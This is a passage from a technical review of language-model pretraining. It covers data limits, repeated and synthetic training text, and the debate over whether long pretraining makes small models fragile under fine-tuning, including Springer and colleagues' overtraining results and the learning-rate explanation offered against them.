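| Refit (2024) | 0.027 (half the earlier gain) | 2,500 trillion | 13 billion |
| Refit (2024) | 0.053 (the whole gain) | unreachable | 23 billion |

With the published constants, the half gain takes 20 times the original training compute by adding tokens and about 2.5 times by adding parameters. The token counts in the table are far larger than in any run so far, and they depend heavily on the floor E, which is uncertain. The parameter counts are more reliable because the runs behind Hoffmann's formula included models of up to 16 billion parameters, and the two sets of constants give almost the same size term.

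### Llama 3 8B and 70B

Meta trained both of the first Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, so they are well suited to comparing model sizes. With either set of constants, the predicted loss is about 0.09 nats lower for the 70-billion-parameter model than for the 8-billion-parameter one. The published constants give almost exactly the same reduction when the smaller model's training data grows from 1 to 15 trillion tokens. Even with unlimited text, the 8-billion-parameter model would have a slightly higher loss than the 70-billion-parameter model has at 15 trillion tokens.

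In Meta's model card for Llama 3, the 8-billion-parameter base model scored 66.6 on MMLU and the 70-billion-parameter base model scored 79.5. On TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, they scored 78.5 and 89.7, so the larger model made about half as many mistakes. The training data ended in March 2023 for the smaller model and December 2023 for the larger one, but nine extra months of web pages should matter little for MMLU.

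Marin 8B gained about 1.6 points on MMLU each time its training tokens doubled. At that rate, an 8-billion-parameter model would need eight more doublings, or about 3,800 trillion tokens, to close a 12.9-point gap. This estimate favors long training because it assumes that the gain per doubling never shrinks.

The larger model takes almost nine times as much compute to train on the same text and to generate each token. For training alone, that is still far less compute than training the smaller model on 256 times as many tokens.

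### How much text is left

There may not be 3,800 trillion tokens to train on. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, later updated with figures for 2024) estimates the supply from the size of Google's index, which it puts at about 250 billion pages, with roughly 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and 4 bytes per token. After allowing for the uncertainty in each figure, it gives a median of 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% range of 130 to 2,100 trillion. Common Crawl, the archive behind most open datasets, holds about 130 trillion. A separate estimate based on how much people write online gave 3,100 trillion for the whole web, including pages that search engines can't reach.

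Most of that text is poor or duplicated. Villalobos and colleagues think developers can use 10% to 40% of deduplicated web text without much loss of quality, and they allowed for up to a fivefold gain from repeating it. Epoch AI's web summary of the update, *Will we run out of data?*, puts the effective stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% range of 100 to 1,000 trillion. With the published constants, an 8-billion-parameter model would need about 300 trillion tokens to get half of its earlier gain.

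The stock also grows slowly. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, put the growth of web text at about 3% a year, while pretraining compute grows fourfold. Villalobos and colleagues projected that the largest training sets would reach the size of the stock between 2026 and 2032, with a median of 2028. Models with 1 to 70 billion parameters are further from that limit, since their longest runs have used 36 to 38 trillion tokens, about an eighth of the estimated stock.

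Open developers meet the limit sooner than these totals suggest, because they depend on public datasets. DCLM Baseline, Marin 8B's main early source, has about 4 trillion tokens. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining* that roughly 80% of these are duplicates, and the deduplicated version they started from had 769 billion tokens. Marin's first 3.78 trillion tokens must therefore have included a lot of repetition. The shortage is worst in specialised text, which helped EvoLM most. FineMath, the source of EvoLM's mathematics text, has about 50 billion tokens, compared with about 1.3 trillion in FineWeb-Edu.

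### Training on the same text again

When text is scarce, the obvious response is to train on it more than once. Muennighoff and colleagues (2023) found that about four passes over the same data were nearly as good as fresh data, and that further passes were worth less. Developers have relied on that rule since. Chai and Xiong (2026) measured the value of repeated tokens directly in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* If a model trained twice on a billion tokens reaches the same loss as one trained once on 1.9 billion fresh tokens, the second pass was equivalent to 0.9 billion fresh tokens, so each repeated token is worth 0.9 of a fresh one.

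They trained models of 23 to 361 million parameters for 1 to 16 passes. Tokens in a second pass were worth 0.87 to 1.02 of a fresh token whatever the size of the model or the training budget. The average value of repeated tokens fell to one half after a number of passes that grew with training length:

passes ≈ 2.7 × (tokens per parameter)^0.24.

The formula gives four or five passes over the data at ratios up to 20 tokens per parameter, and about ten at 300. It gives about 16 at Llama 3 8B's ratio of 1,875, though that ratio is well outside the tested range.

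Chai and Xiong also fitted the loss that repetition costs compared with the same amount of fresh text:

extra loss = 0.0203 × z^1.07 bits per byte, where z = (passes − 1) × parameters ÷ unique tokens.

An 8-billion-parameter model could train for five passes on the best 3 trillion tokens a developer can find, instead of one pass on 15 trillion. In that case z is about 0.011, and the repetition adds about 0.0005 nats per token to the loss, far less than even the lowest estimate of the gain from one more doubling. Small models can therefore repeat text with almost no increase in loss, at least if a law fitted to models 20 times smaller still applies.

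This strengthens the case for strict filtering. Throwing away four fifths of the text does little harm to an 8-billion-parameter model if the remaining fifth is noticeably better. Fang and colleagues showed in 2025 that repeated training on filtered text can beat a single pass over a pool ten times larger if the developer tunes the settings that prevent overfitting (reported in Min, 2026, *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*). The order of the text also matters. When Chai and Xiong repeated each block of data several times in a row, instead of returning to it on later passes, the loss rose by as much as 0.46 bits per byte, a very large increase.

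Repetition becomes a real constraint only for much larger models. With 1 billion unique tokens, the best number of passes over the data fell from about 15 for a 127-million-parameter model to 4 for one with 2 billion. In Chai and Xiong's fit for a fixed pool of text, extra compute goes into both a larger model and more passes, until more of either makes the loss worse. That point came at about three unique tokens per parameter. With 15 trillion unique tokens, the same ratio would allow a model of four to five trillion parameters, so a shortage of text is no reason to keep a model at 8 billion. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* goes further, with a formula in which a larger model trained for fewer passes does better beyond a certain compute budget.

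Kim and colleagues studied how much models can gain from a fixed pool of just 200 million tokens when compute is unlimited. With standard settings, too many passes over the data caused overfitting, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. They then raised weight decay to about 30 times its usual value for the largest models. Weight decay discourages memorising by pulling parameters towards zero, and with the higher values the loss fell steadily as models got larger. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained models lowered the loss further, and combining both methods would match a standard recipe with 5.17 times as much data.

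A fivefold saving in tokens would help a heavily overtrained small model less than doubling its parameters would. If the saving held at 15 trillion tokens, it would be like training on 78 trillion, which would lower an 8-billion-parameter model's loss by 0.014 to 0.031 nats, depending on the constants. Doubling the parameters would lower it by about 0.037 nats. The method is more promising for subjects with little available text. When Kim and colleagues continued pretraining on mathematics text, repeated passes over 4 billion tokens with several averaged models beat the standard method on all 73 billion.

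Other groups have found more ways to keep repeated passes over the same data useful. Min used smaller batches to get a 1.5-billion-parameter model to benefit from 20 passes instead of 8. Also splitting the documents into new sequences on each pass and adjusting the weight decay and token embeddings raised the number of useful passes to 32. In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied the text on each pass, for instance by replacing some tokens at random or reversing the sequence. This lowered the best loss of a 150-million-parameter model from 4.015 to 3.805.

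These experiments used pools of 75 million to 3 billion tokens, thousands of times smaller than a real pretraining set. Small batches also slow training, and adding chips cannot remove the delay because the steps must run one after another. Min estimates that a 70-billion-parameter model could take more than 20 years to get nearly everything it can from 10 trillion unique tokens.

### Rewritten and synthetic text

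A developer can also make new text, usually by having a language model rewrite existing documents as tutorials, tables or lists of questions and answers. Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, worked out how much of it to use when the cost of writing counts against the training budget. For a model with N parameters, T training tokens, a share R of rewritten tokens and a rewriter with M parameters,

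total operations = 6NT + 4MRT.

The second part is the compute used to read each original text and write the new version. If a 1.7-billion-parameter rewriter produced 32% of an 8-billion-parameter model's 15 trillion training tokens, the rewriting would add about 5% to the training compute. An 8-billion-parameter rewriter would add about 21%, and a 70-billion-parameter rewriter would use nearly twice as much compute as the training itself. A developer can spread this compute across several models by training them on the same rewritten text.

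The best share of rewritten text grew with the training budget, from under 10% at 3 × 10¹⁸ operations to 32% at 10²². The team fitted its formula to small runs, then trained a 22-billion-parameter model with 10²² operations, and the loss was within 1.1% of the forecast. Across 16 kinds of text, the model averaged 0.983 bits per byte, compared with 1.061 for an otherwise identical model trained only on the original documents.

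Most of that gain was on kinds of text that the original documents covered poorly. The loss fell from 1.106 to 0.694 bits per byte on program code, but only from 0.726 to 0.716 on Wikipedia articles, and it rose very slightly on one collection of ordinary English web pages. The rewriter had trained on code and mathematics collections, so its rewrites probably included some of that knowledge. The rewrites also helped less when the team started from DCLM text instead of FineWeb-Edu.

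The model was also very far from overtrained. A budget of 10²² operations is enough to train a 22-billion-parameter model on only about 75 billion tokens, or 3.4 per parameter. The best share could be quite different for an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 1,875 tokens per parameter.

In a second experiment, the team removed almost all outside knowledge by giving each model a pool of 5 billion tokens and a rewriter of the same size, trained on that pool and a small set of example rewrites. Models of up to 3 billion parameters reached a lower loss with these rewrites than by repeating the original text. On question answering, however, repetition worked better for the 3-billion-parameter model until the budget exceeded the equivalent of six passes.

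Yang and colleagues reached a similar result at a larger scale. They trained a synthesizer on pairs of related documents, such as a scientific paper and the code that implements it, to write a new document related to any given one. A 3-billion-parameter model trained on up to 1 trillion tokens, including this synthetic text, did better than one that repeated its 50 billion unique tokens 20 times, and recovered much of the advantage of having 20 times more real text. Repeating 50 billion tokens 20 times is a demanding test, but an 8-billion-parameter model with 15 trillion fresh tokens would need far fewer passes.

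Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch (2026), in *FineInstructions*, turned web documents into more than a billion instruction-and-answer pairs. They used 18 million templates based on real users' questions and copied at least 80% of each answer from the document. With the same number of tokens, pretraining on the pairs gave better free-form answers than pretraining on the original documents. These tests measure how well a model replies to requests, which fine-tuning also teaches, so fine-tuning may remove part of the advantage. Marin similarly found that adding text formatted as tasks raised benchmark scores when adding high-quality prose did not.

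Text from a stronger model can be several times as effective per token as real text, but Yang and colleagues' review of earlier work notes that the trained model's performance soon levels off near that of the model that wrote the text. Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues found that a model can exceed this limit. Their 22-billion-parameter model predicted 10 of the 16 kinds of text better than the 1.7-billion-parameter model that rewrote its training text, even though the smaller model had trained with about ten times as much compute. They also cite an earlier study in which the benefit of synthetic mathematics flattened at about 300 billion tokens. Synthetic text is a good way to add a missing subject cheaply, but no one has shown that it can replace tens of trillions of tokens of fresh text for a small model.

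### The reply from developers who serve small models

Someone who needs an 8-billion-parameter model for its low running cost could fairly object to the comparisons with larger models. An 82-billion-parameter model would cost about ten times as much per answer and wouldn't fit on a phone.

The strength of this reply depends on how many tokens the model serves and what each one costs. With the published constants, the serving formula gives the same loss for an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 300 trillion tokens as for a 20-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion. The smaller model takes about 1.2 × 10²⁵ more operations to train but saves about 25 billion operations on every token it serves, so it uses less total compute after roughly 500 trillion served tokens. At 100 billion tokens a day, reaching that point takes nearly 14 years. If each generated token costs as much as six training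 tokens, as in Sardana and colleagues' estimate of real hardware, the smaller model becomes cheaper after about 28 trillion tokens, or nine months.

With Epoch AI's refit, the comparison is between a 13-billion-parameter model and an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 2,500 trillion tokens, and the two break-even points rise to about 12,000 trillion and 670 trillion. Even a very popular service would struggle to justify that much training, and there isn't enough text for it. Extending a long run slightly can be worthwhile when demand is high, but more training can't make up for a smaller model indefinitely.

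The objection does not apply to better data, since it adds nothing to the cost of generating an answer. A developer who must stay at 8 billion parameters can still filter the training data more strictly, repeat the best text, add mathematics or code, and pay to have text rewritten.

A larger model can also improve a small one without being deployed itself. In distillation, a small model learns to imitate the predictions of a larger model or a group of models. Kim and colleagues distilled eight 300-million-parameter models into a single model of the same size, which kept 83% of the gain from averaging all eight. Meta's 1- and 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 models began as cut-down copies of an 8-billion-parameter model. Developers can therefore spend compute on a large model and pass some of the benefit to a small one. This is easy for a company that already has a flagship model, but training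 a large model first is expensive for a team that wants only the small one.

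## The case that long pretraining makes models harder to fine-tune

Developers who favour longer pretraining runs and those who favour larger models disagree about cost, but both assume that extra tokens do no harm, even when they add little. Springer and colleagues tested that assumption and found a model for which it was false. The base model improved throughout pretraining, but after fine-tuning, an earlier checkpoint performed better than the one with the most pretraining.

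Researchers had already found a similar effect, called loss of plasticity, in smaller networks. When a network is trained on one task after another, particularly in reinforcement learning, extra training can leave it worse at learning anything new. In much of that work, the early training was poor preparation for the later task. The same loss is more surprising in a language model, because web text is supposed to be good preparation for almost everything.

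### Three models and their checkpoints

Springer and colleagues took six checkpoints from each of three open models. The ratios in the table use rounded model sizes.

| Model | Checkpoints (trillions of tokens) | Tokens per parameter at the last one |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 0.04, 0.5, 1.5, 1.9, 2.4, 3.1 | 3,100 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.08, 0.5, 1.9, 2.5, 3.1, 3.9 | 560 |
| Amber 7B | 0.12, 0.31, 0.75, 0.94, 1.1, 1.3 | 190 |

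They fine-tuned the checkpoints in three ways. The first used Anthropic-HH, a set of about 180,000 instructions, each with a better and a worse answer, and trained on the better answers only. The second used 200,000 random examples from Tülu, a mixture of public instruction datasets. The third used LLaVA, a method for teaching a language model to answer questions about images. It trains a small adapter between a vision model and the language model, then fine-tunes the whole system.

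A learning rate that suits one checkpoint may be far too high for another, so using one rate for all of them could by itself have produced a decline. For the instruction datasets, the team trained each checkpoint at seven rates, from 0.000001 to 0.0002, and kept whichever gave the best score on the skill being taught. They averaged results over three fine-tuning runs.

For instruction following, that score came from AlpacaEval, in which a judge (here Llama 3 70B) picks the better of two answers, one from the model being tested and one from a reference model. The usual reference is GPT-4, but models this small almost never beat it. The team instead used a reference with the same architecture and fine-tuning data, so a score near 50% means the model is about as good as its reference, and scores for different models are not comparable. For LLaVA, they averaged five tests of image understanding.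 They also ran multiple-choice tests, including ARC, HellaSwag, Winogrande and PIQA (practical questions about everyday objects), to measure how fine-tuning affected the model's general abilities.

### The drop in OLMo-1B

Before fine-tuning, OLMo-1B improved on every test as pretraining continued up to 3 trillion tokens. After fine-tuning on Anthropic-HH, the 3-trillion checkpoint scored up to 3% lower on AlpacaEval than the 2.3-trillion checkpoint and about 2% lower on ARC, with similar declines on HellaSwag and PIQA. It scored about the same as the 1.5-trillion checkpoint, which had half as much pretraining. Springer and colleagues also found a decline after fine-tuning on Tülu, and estimated that the decline began at about 2.5 trillion tokens for both datasets.

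After LLaVA fine-tuning, scores on image questions kept rising with more pretraining, but the models lost more of their earlier abilities. On PIQA, the loss was large enough that the longest-trained model did worse than models with less pretraining. On ARC, HellaSwag and Winogrande, the gap between the base model and the fine-tuned model widened.

*Don't just train for performance*, a blog essay about the OLMo-1B results, distinguishes two qualities of a base model, plasticity (how well it learns a new task) and robustness (how much of its other abilities it keeps). Larger models tend to have more of both. According to the essay, adding tokens without adding parameters doesn't reliably bring the same benefit, which makes the OLMo-1B result an argument for larger models as well as for shorter runs.

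The 7-billion-parameter OLMo model showed no drop up to 3 trillion tokens under the same fine-tuning and tests. Springer and colleagues state this in one version of their paper but omit it from the main text of the conference version, so someone who reads only that version could easily think that all three models declined. They do not list a drop for Amber either.

Neither 7-billion-parameter model was trained on nearly as many tokens per parameter as OLMo-1B. OLMo-1B's decline began at about 2,500 tokens per parameter, while OLMo-2-7B had reached only 440 at 3 trillion tokens and would need about 17 trillion to reach the same ratio. Nobody has shown that tokens per parameter is the right measure for this effect. If it is, Llama 3 8B (1,875 tokens per parameter) stopped a little before the decline would begin, while SmolLM3 3B (3,700) and Liquid AI's 2.6-billion-parameter model (12,600) are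 well past that point.

### Adding noise to the weights

Checkpoints from a single run differ in learning rate as well as token count. To remove the difference in learning rate, Springer and colleagues pretrained separate models with 15, 30 and 90 million parameters (not counting token embeddings) on 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 billion tokens of web text from the C4 dataset. Each run followed its own cosine schedule down to a learning rate of zero. With 128 billion tokens, the 30-million-parameter model was trained on more than 4,000 tokens per parameter.

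Their simplest test involved no fine-tuning at all. They added a random number to every weight:

new weight = trained weight + γ × (random number with the spread of that layer's starting weights).

Springer and colleagues varied the noise strength, γ, from 0.0025 to 0.04. They scaled the noise to the spread of the weights before training, so a briefly trained model and a heavily trained one received the same amount of noise at a given γ. They then compared perplexity on C4 text before and after adding the noise.

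More pretraining lowered the perplexity of the model without added noise, as expected, but it also made the same amount of noise more harmful. The team used the term "progressive sensitivity" to mean that a parameter change of a fixed size does more damage the longer a model has been pretrained.

The noisy model's perplexity is the base model's perplexity plus the damage from the noise. Early in pretraining, the base model's perplexity falls faster than the damage grows, so the noisy model improves. Later the damage grows faster, and the noisy model gets worse. Its perplexity follows a U-shaped curve as pretraining tokens increase. Springer and colleagues call the token count at the bottom of the U the inflection point, and pretraining beyond it catastrophic overtraining.

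Stronger noise moved the inflection point to a lower token count, and weaker noise moved it to a higher one, possibly beyond any run a developer would pay for. A model's inflection point therefore depends on the kind of change made to the model and the test used to measure the effect.

As returns diminish, a smaller increase in forgetting is enough to make further pretraining hurt the fine-tuned model. Growing the training data from 15 to 30 trillion tokens lowers an 8-billion-parameter model's loss on general text by roughly 0.007 to 0.015 nats, so any larger increase in forgetting would cancel the benefit, at least by that measure. Between one and two trillion tokens, it would take two to three times as much extra forgetting to cancel the gain.

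### Fine-tuning the small models

Unlike random noise, fine-tuning pushes the weights towards something useful, so in the second experiment Springer and colleagues fine-tuned the small models on real data. They used ten datasets, most of them classification tasks such as sorting film reviews into positive and negative, along with grade-school mathematics, Python code and questions about social situations. They tried 27 learning rates and, for each result, measured perplexity on C4, to gauge what the model had retained, and on new examples of the task.

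Fine-tuning with a fixed learning rate produced the same pattern as the noise test. A given rate moved the weights about the same distance however long the model had been pretrained. Fine-tuning raised C4 perplexity more in models with more pretraining, and higher rates made the increase larger. At the higher rates, C4 perplexity after fine-tuning first fell and then rose as pretraining continued. At some rates, perplexity on the fine-tuning task also eventually rose.

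A practitioner would tune the learning rate for each model, and a heavily pretrained model may need a lower one. But a lower rate also moves the weights less, and if it is too low, the model doesn't learn the task properly. The outcome depends on how quickly the best learning rate falls as pretraining gets longer. If it stays the same, longer pretraining makes the fine-tuned model worse both on the task and on general text. If it falls slowly, the task score keeps improving while general ability declines. If it falls quickly, both improve.

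Springer and colleagues tested this by choosing the learning rate that gave the best results on the task for each model. The table shows where the 30-million-parameter models still got worse beyond some amount of pretraining.

| Fine-tuning data | General web text | The task itself |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics word problems (GSM8K) | worse | no decline reported |
| Python code | worse | no decline reported |
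| Social situations (SIQA) | no decline reported | no decline reported |
| Film reviews (MR) | worse | no decline reported |
| Whether one sentence implies another (RTE) | worse | worse |
| Types of question (TREC) | no decline reported | worse |

With a well-chosen learning rate, long pretraining still helped, or at least did no harm, on four of the six tasks. The harm was mostly to performance on general text. This is milder than "catastrophic" suggests, and closer to the LLaVA result than the Anthropic-HH one. A developer can reduce the harm by fine-tuning at a learning rate below the best one, but the model will then score worse on the task.

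The team also checked whether sharpness could account for the sensitivity. Sharpness describes how steeply the loss rises when the weights move slightly, and for small enough movements it predicts the damage from noise exactly:

expected rise in loss = ½ × (noise strength)² × (sum of the loss's curvatures in all directions).

For models pretrained on 32, 64 and 128 billion tokens, the loss predicted from curvature at the starting point closely matched the real loss after tiny disturbances. For disturbances as large as those in actual fine-tuning, the real loss was substantially higher than predicted, so curvature at the starting point understates the harm.

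### A network that learns one feature at a time

The theoretical part of the paper explains how learning more could by itself make a model more fragile. It uses a network far simpler than a language model, with two linear layers that each multiply their input by a matrix. The network's task is to match a d × d target matrix.

Any such matrix breaks down into d independent features, each with a strength σ (its singular value). The loss is the sum of σ² over the features the network has not yet learned. Earlier mathematical work had shown that a network of this kind, starting from very small weights, learns its features from strongest to weakest. A longer-pretrained network has therefore learned more features, and the later ones are weaker.

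Now add random noise with variance γ² to every entry of both matrices. After n features, the expected loss is

loss = (σ² of every unlearned feature, added up) + 2dγ² × (σ of every learned feature, added up) + d³γ⁴.

The middle term is the source of the trouble. The network stores a feature of strength σ as a weight of √σ in each layer, and the weight in one layer amplifies the noise in the other. Every learned feature is one more channel through which noise can reach the output. Learning the n-th feature removes σₙ² from the first term and adds 2dγ²σₙ to the second, so the loss changes by

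σₙ × (2dγ² − σₙ).

The feature is worth learning only if its strength is greater than 2dγ², because learning a weaker one does more harm than good once noise is added.

For example, in a network with three features of strengths 2, 1 and 0.3, and noise with γ² = 0.1, the threshold is 2 × 3 × 0.1 = 0.6.

| Features learned | Loss without noise | Added by noise | Loss with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.09 | 0.27 | 5.36 |
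| 1 | 1.09 | 1.47 | 2.56 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 2.07 | 2.16 |
| 3 | 0 | 2.25 | 2.25 |

Without noise, learning the third feature completes the task. With noise, it raises the loss from 2.16 to 2.25, so the inflection point comes after the second feature. Doubling γ² to 0.2 raises the threshold to 1.2, and training should then stop after the first feature. With γ² = 0.04, the threshold is only 0.24, and all three features are worth learning. In the small language models, stronger noise also made the inflection point come earlier.

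Springer and colleagues describe the decline in this setting as inevitable, which is true only if the noise is strong enough to outweigh at least the weakest feature. Language models may meet this condition easily, since text probably contains an enormous number of rare, weak patterns, and most of the last tokens in a long run go toward learning them.

### The mismatch that the fine-tuning theorem needs

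For fine-tuning, the theory assumes a new task with the same features as the old one but different strengths. Gradient descent moves each feature the network has learned from its pretraining strength p to its fine-tuning strength f. A feature the network never learned in pretraining stays at zero, because both of its weights are zero and neither can grow while the other is.

Learning one more feature in pretraining therefore lowers the loss on the original task by p², and fine-tuning then raises it by (f − p)². Each feature whose strength changes adds to the forgetting, which is progressive sensitivity again. The final loss on the original task rises when fine-tuning adds more than pretraining removed, which happens when f is more than twice p.

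The formal theorem makes a stronger assumption, that beyond some point in the list the new task needs every feature at more than four times its pretraining strength. The extra margin covers approximations in the proof. Under that assumption, and with no limit on how far fine-tuning moves the weights, the loss on the original task rises with each further feature learned. The team also analysed a penalty of strength λ that holds the weights near their starting point. The penalty raises the threshold from 2 to 2 + λ, which delays the rise in loss, but the network then never fully learns the new task.

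This describes real fine-tuning only to the extent that fitting the new data requires weak features at several times their old strength. Chat-style answers are rare in web text but make up all of an instruction dataset, so the assumption is plausible for some features. Extra pretraining remains a net gain if fine-tuning leaves most weak features roughly as they were, and neither helps nor harms if fine-tuning removes them.

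The theorem also explains only half of what happened to OLMo-1B. Suppose the new task needs the three features from the example at strengths 2, 1 and 1.5. After fine-tuning, a network that stopped pretraining after two features has a loss of 0.09 on the original task, and one that learned all three has a loss of 1.44, so longer pretraining made the forgetting much worse. On the new task, though, the first network has a loss of 2.25 because it cannot learn the third feature, and the second has a loss of zero. Without the penalty, more pretraining always helps with the new task in this model. The theory can explain the falling scores on ARC and PIQA, but not the fall on AlpacaEval, which measures the skill OLMo-1B was being fine-tuned for.

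### How far the result reaches

An early workshop summary by Springer and colleagues called catastrophic overtraining "both fundamental and universal". The full paper presents the universality of progressive sensitivity only as a conjecture. The evidence from models of realistic size is more limited than either wording suggests.

The estimate that performance after fine-tuning starts to decline at 2.5 trillion pretraining tokens comes from one model with 1 billion parameters, OLMo-1B. Only one of its six checkpoints was trained past that amount, so a single data point shows the decline. Wen and colleagues later found that neighbouring checkpoints of much larger models can differ widely in how they generalise, and that some of the difference survives fine-tuning. Repeating the fine-tuning three times does not rule out a weak final checkpoint, because all three runs start from it.

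The differences are also small. ARC's harder half has 1,172 test questions, so a single score has a standard error of about 1.4 points, and a 2% decline on that test alone would be weak evidence. The evidence is stronger because scores on AlpacaEval, ARC, HellaSwag and PIQA all moved in the same direction, and the decline appeared with two instruction datasets.

The last checkpoint also had the lowest learning rate, and a falling learning rate may itself make a model more fragile. The controlled runs avoid this problem, but the largest of them had 90 million parameters, about a ninetieth the size of Llama 3 8B. They also measured perplexity instead of the skills people use a model for. A 30-million-parameter model can store very little knowledge, so learning a new task may force it to overwrite old knowledge that a larger model could keep.

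Springer and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning, with datasets from 2022 and 2023 for the three open models. They left reinforcement learning to future work, although developers of recent models such as Olmo 3 rely on it heavily.

### Later tests on the same model

Patil, Lobacheva and colleagues (2026) replicated the decline in OLMo-1B in *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift*. They used Anthropic-HH and Tülu to fine-tune checkpoints from the same pretraining run, with three learning rates and three random seeds. With ordinary fine-tuning, performance fell as pretraining got longer. This makes it unlikely that an accident in the original fine-tuning set-up produced the result, but the decline could still be peculiar to this one pretraining run, since both teams used the same checkpoints.

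Patil and colleagues also changed the fine-tuning method, mixing the pretraining loss into the early steps and gradually phasing it out. The models then held steady or improved with longer pretraining, and the best Tülu result came from the final checkpoint, supposedly the most damaged one. The harm from extra pretraining tokens in OLMo-1B therefore depends partly on how abruptly fine-tuning begins.

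Other small models show related signs. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, by members of the original group, reports that OLMo-2-1B keeps more of its accuracy after fine-tuning if a short phase of training for lower sharpness follows its first 4 trillion tokens. The small decline on reasoning outside mathematics in the EvoLM models of Qi and colleagues may be another sign.

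*The Butterfly Effect* (2025) tests fragility by measuring whether two copies of a model, fine-tuned with a tiny difference between them, end up at similar solutions or at ones separated by a barrier of high loss. For image models, longer pretraining made the outcome more stable. For OLMo checkpoints fine-tuned on GSM8K, longer pretraining could make it less stable, which fits with progressive sensitivity. An unstable outcome isn't necessarily worse, so this is indirect evidence about final scores.

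Isik and colleagues (2024), whose work Springer and colleagues cite, fitted scaling laws for models fine-tuned to translate and saw no decline from longer pretraining.

### Models of 3 to 8 billion parameters

Developers need to know whether the drop appears in models of 3 to 8 billion parameters after 10 to 15 trillion tokens. In the closest test, reported in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) fine-tuned checkpoints of several open models, including SmolLM3 3B, for 500 steps on Anthropic-HH. They measured forgetting as the fall in average accuracy on six multiple-choice tests between the base model and the fine-tuned one.

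At high fine-tuning learning rates, later checkpoints generally forgot more. In SmolLM3, forgetting rose suddenly at the point in pretraining where its developers began to lower the learning rate. Fine-tuning also shifted the model's internal representations by a constant amount at checkpoints before that point, and by much more at later ones. The results with Tülu 3, a newer instruction dataset, were similar.

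Rofin and colleagues also ran a version of the noise test on full-sized models, adding very small random changes to the weights and measuring how much the predictions moved. For SmolLM3 3B and Apertus 8B, sensitivity stayed flat while the pretraining learning rate was constant, then rose steeply once the rate began to fall. Apertus 8B showed no increase in sensitivity over most of its 13.5 trillion tokens at a constant rate. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that each extra token makes a model a little more fragile, and it makes the learning rate a more likely cause.

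A model can become more sensitive to fine-tuning and forget more, yet still end up with a higher final score. Suppose a base model's average score rises from 60 to 63 between two checkpoints, while the points it loses in fine-tuning rise from 2 to 4. The later checkpoint forgets twice as much but still finishes a point ahead. Springer and colleagues reported a drop in the final score, with a learning rate tuned for each checkpoint. Rofin and colleagues used fixed rates and deliberately left out how well the models performed on new examples of the fine-tuning task, so their results don't show whether SmolLM3 has the same drop.

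One of Wen and colleagues' Olmo 3 32B checkpoints outperformed two later ones after fine-tuning, but the team had picked it because it was unusually strong, so the result is weak evidence about the trend.

A direct replication would fine-tune checkpoints of a 3- to 8-billion-parameter model taken between, say, 5 and 15 trillion pretraining tokens, tune the learning rate for each one, and compare the fine-tuned models on both the new task and the old ones. SmolLM3 and Apertus have public checkpoints over most of that range, so no new pretraining run would be needed. No one seems to have published this experiment.

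## Whether token count or the learning rate causes the damage

In most public runs, a later checkpoint has been trained on more text than an earlier one and has a lower learning rate. Springer and colleagues think the extra text makes a model fragile, while Rofin and colleagues, in an April 2026 paper, blame the falling rate. If the extra tokens cause the damage, a developer has to stop earlier or build a larger model, whereas if the falling rate causes it, the developer can keep all the tokens and change only the last stretch of training.

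### Curvature and forgetting

Both explanations rely on sharpness, and a short derivation shows why it matters. Fine-tuning moves the parameters away from where pretraining left them. Along a straight line from the base model to the fine-tuned one, the pretraining loss at distance s is approximately

loss(s) ≈ loss(0) + slope × s + ½ × curvature × s².

The slope is how steeply the loss rises at the starting point, and the curvature is how fast the slope itself changes. A long pretraining run ends near a low point, where the slope is close to zero, so that term drops out. Forgetting, measured as the rise in pretraining loss, is then

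forgetting ≈ ½ × (distance moved)² × (curvature in that direction).

Suppose fine-tuning moves the parameters a distance of 0.05. If the curvature in that direction is 4, the loss rises by 0.005 nats, too little to notice. If the curvature is 400, the loss rises by 0.5 nats, far more than an 8-billion-parameter model's loss falls between one and 15 trillion pretraining tokens. Moving twice as far would quadruple either increase.

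Curvature differs by direction, and researchers use the word "sharpness" for several summaries of it. Strictly defined, sharpness is the largest curvature in any direction. Adding random noise to the weights tests the average curvature over all directions. Forgetting depends on the curvature in the direction that fine-tuning moves the weights, which a developer usually doesn't know during pretraining.

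*Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (May 2026) tests the formula, which is an approximation, on models with 60 million parameters. It compares the actual rise in pretraining loss after fine-tuning on program code with the rise the formula predicts for the same change in weights. The two were close after short pretraining runs and at low fine-tuning learning rates, but the formula usually predicted too much forgetting after long runs or at high rates. Curvature therefore predicts forgetting well for small weight changes but only roughly for the large ones that most of the dispute is about.

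### The edge of stability

Curvature also limits training itself, which is how the learning rate enters the argument. Take a single parameter x whose loss is ½ × c × x², with the lowest point at zero and curvature c. The slope at x is c × x, so one training step at learning rate r gives

new x = x − r × c × x = (1 − r × c) × x.

With r = 0.1 and c = 15, the multiplier is −0.5. Each step overshoots the low point but lands half as far from it as before, so the parameter settles. With c = 25, the multiplier is −1.5, and each step lands further away than the last. The parameter settles only if r × c is below 2, so the curvature must be below 2 divided by the learning rate.

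Cohen and colleagues found in 2021 that during gradient descent, a network's sharpness (the largest curvature of its loss) tends to rise to about 2/r, where r is the learning rate, and then hover there. They called this the edge of stability. At a constant learning rate, sharpness should therefore plateau however many tokens follow. Cutting the rate raises the limit, so sharpness can climb again. Marin 8B's final learning rate decay, from 0.0017 to 0.000017, raised the limit a hundredfold.

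If the loss landscape is pictured as a river valley, decaying the learning rate lets the model settle into the narrow channel at the bottom, and fine-tuning at a higher rate moves it back towards the banks.

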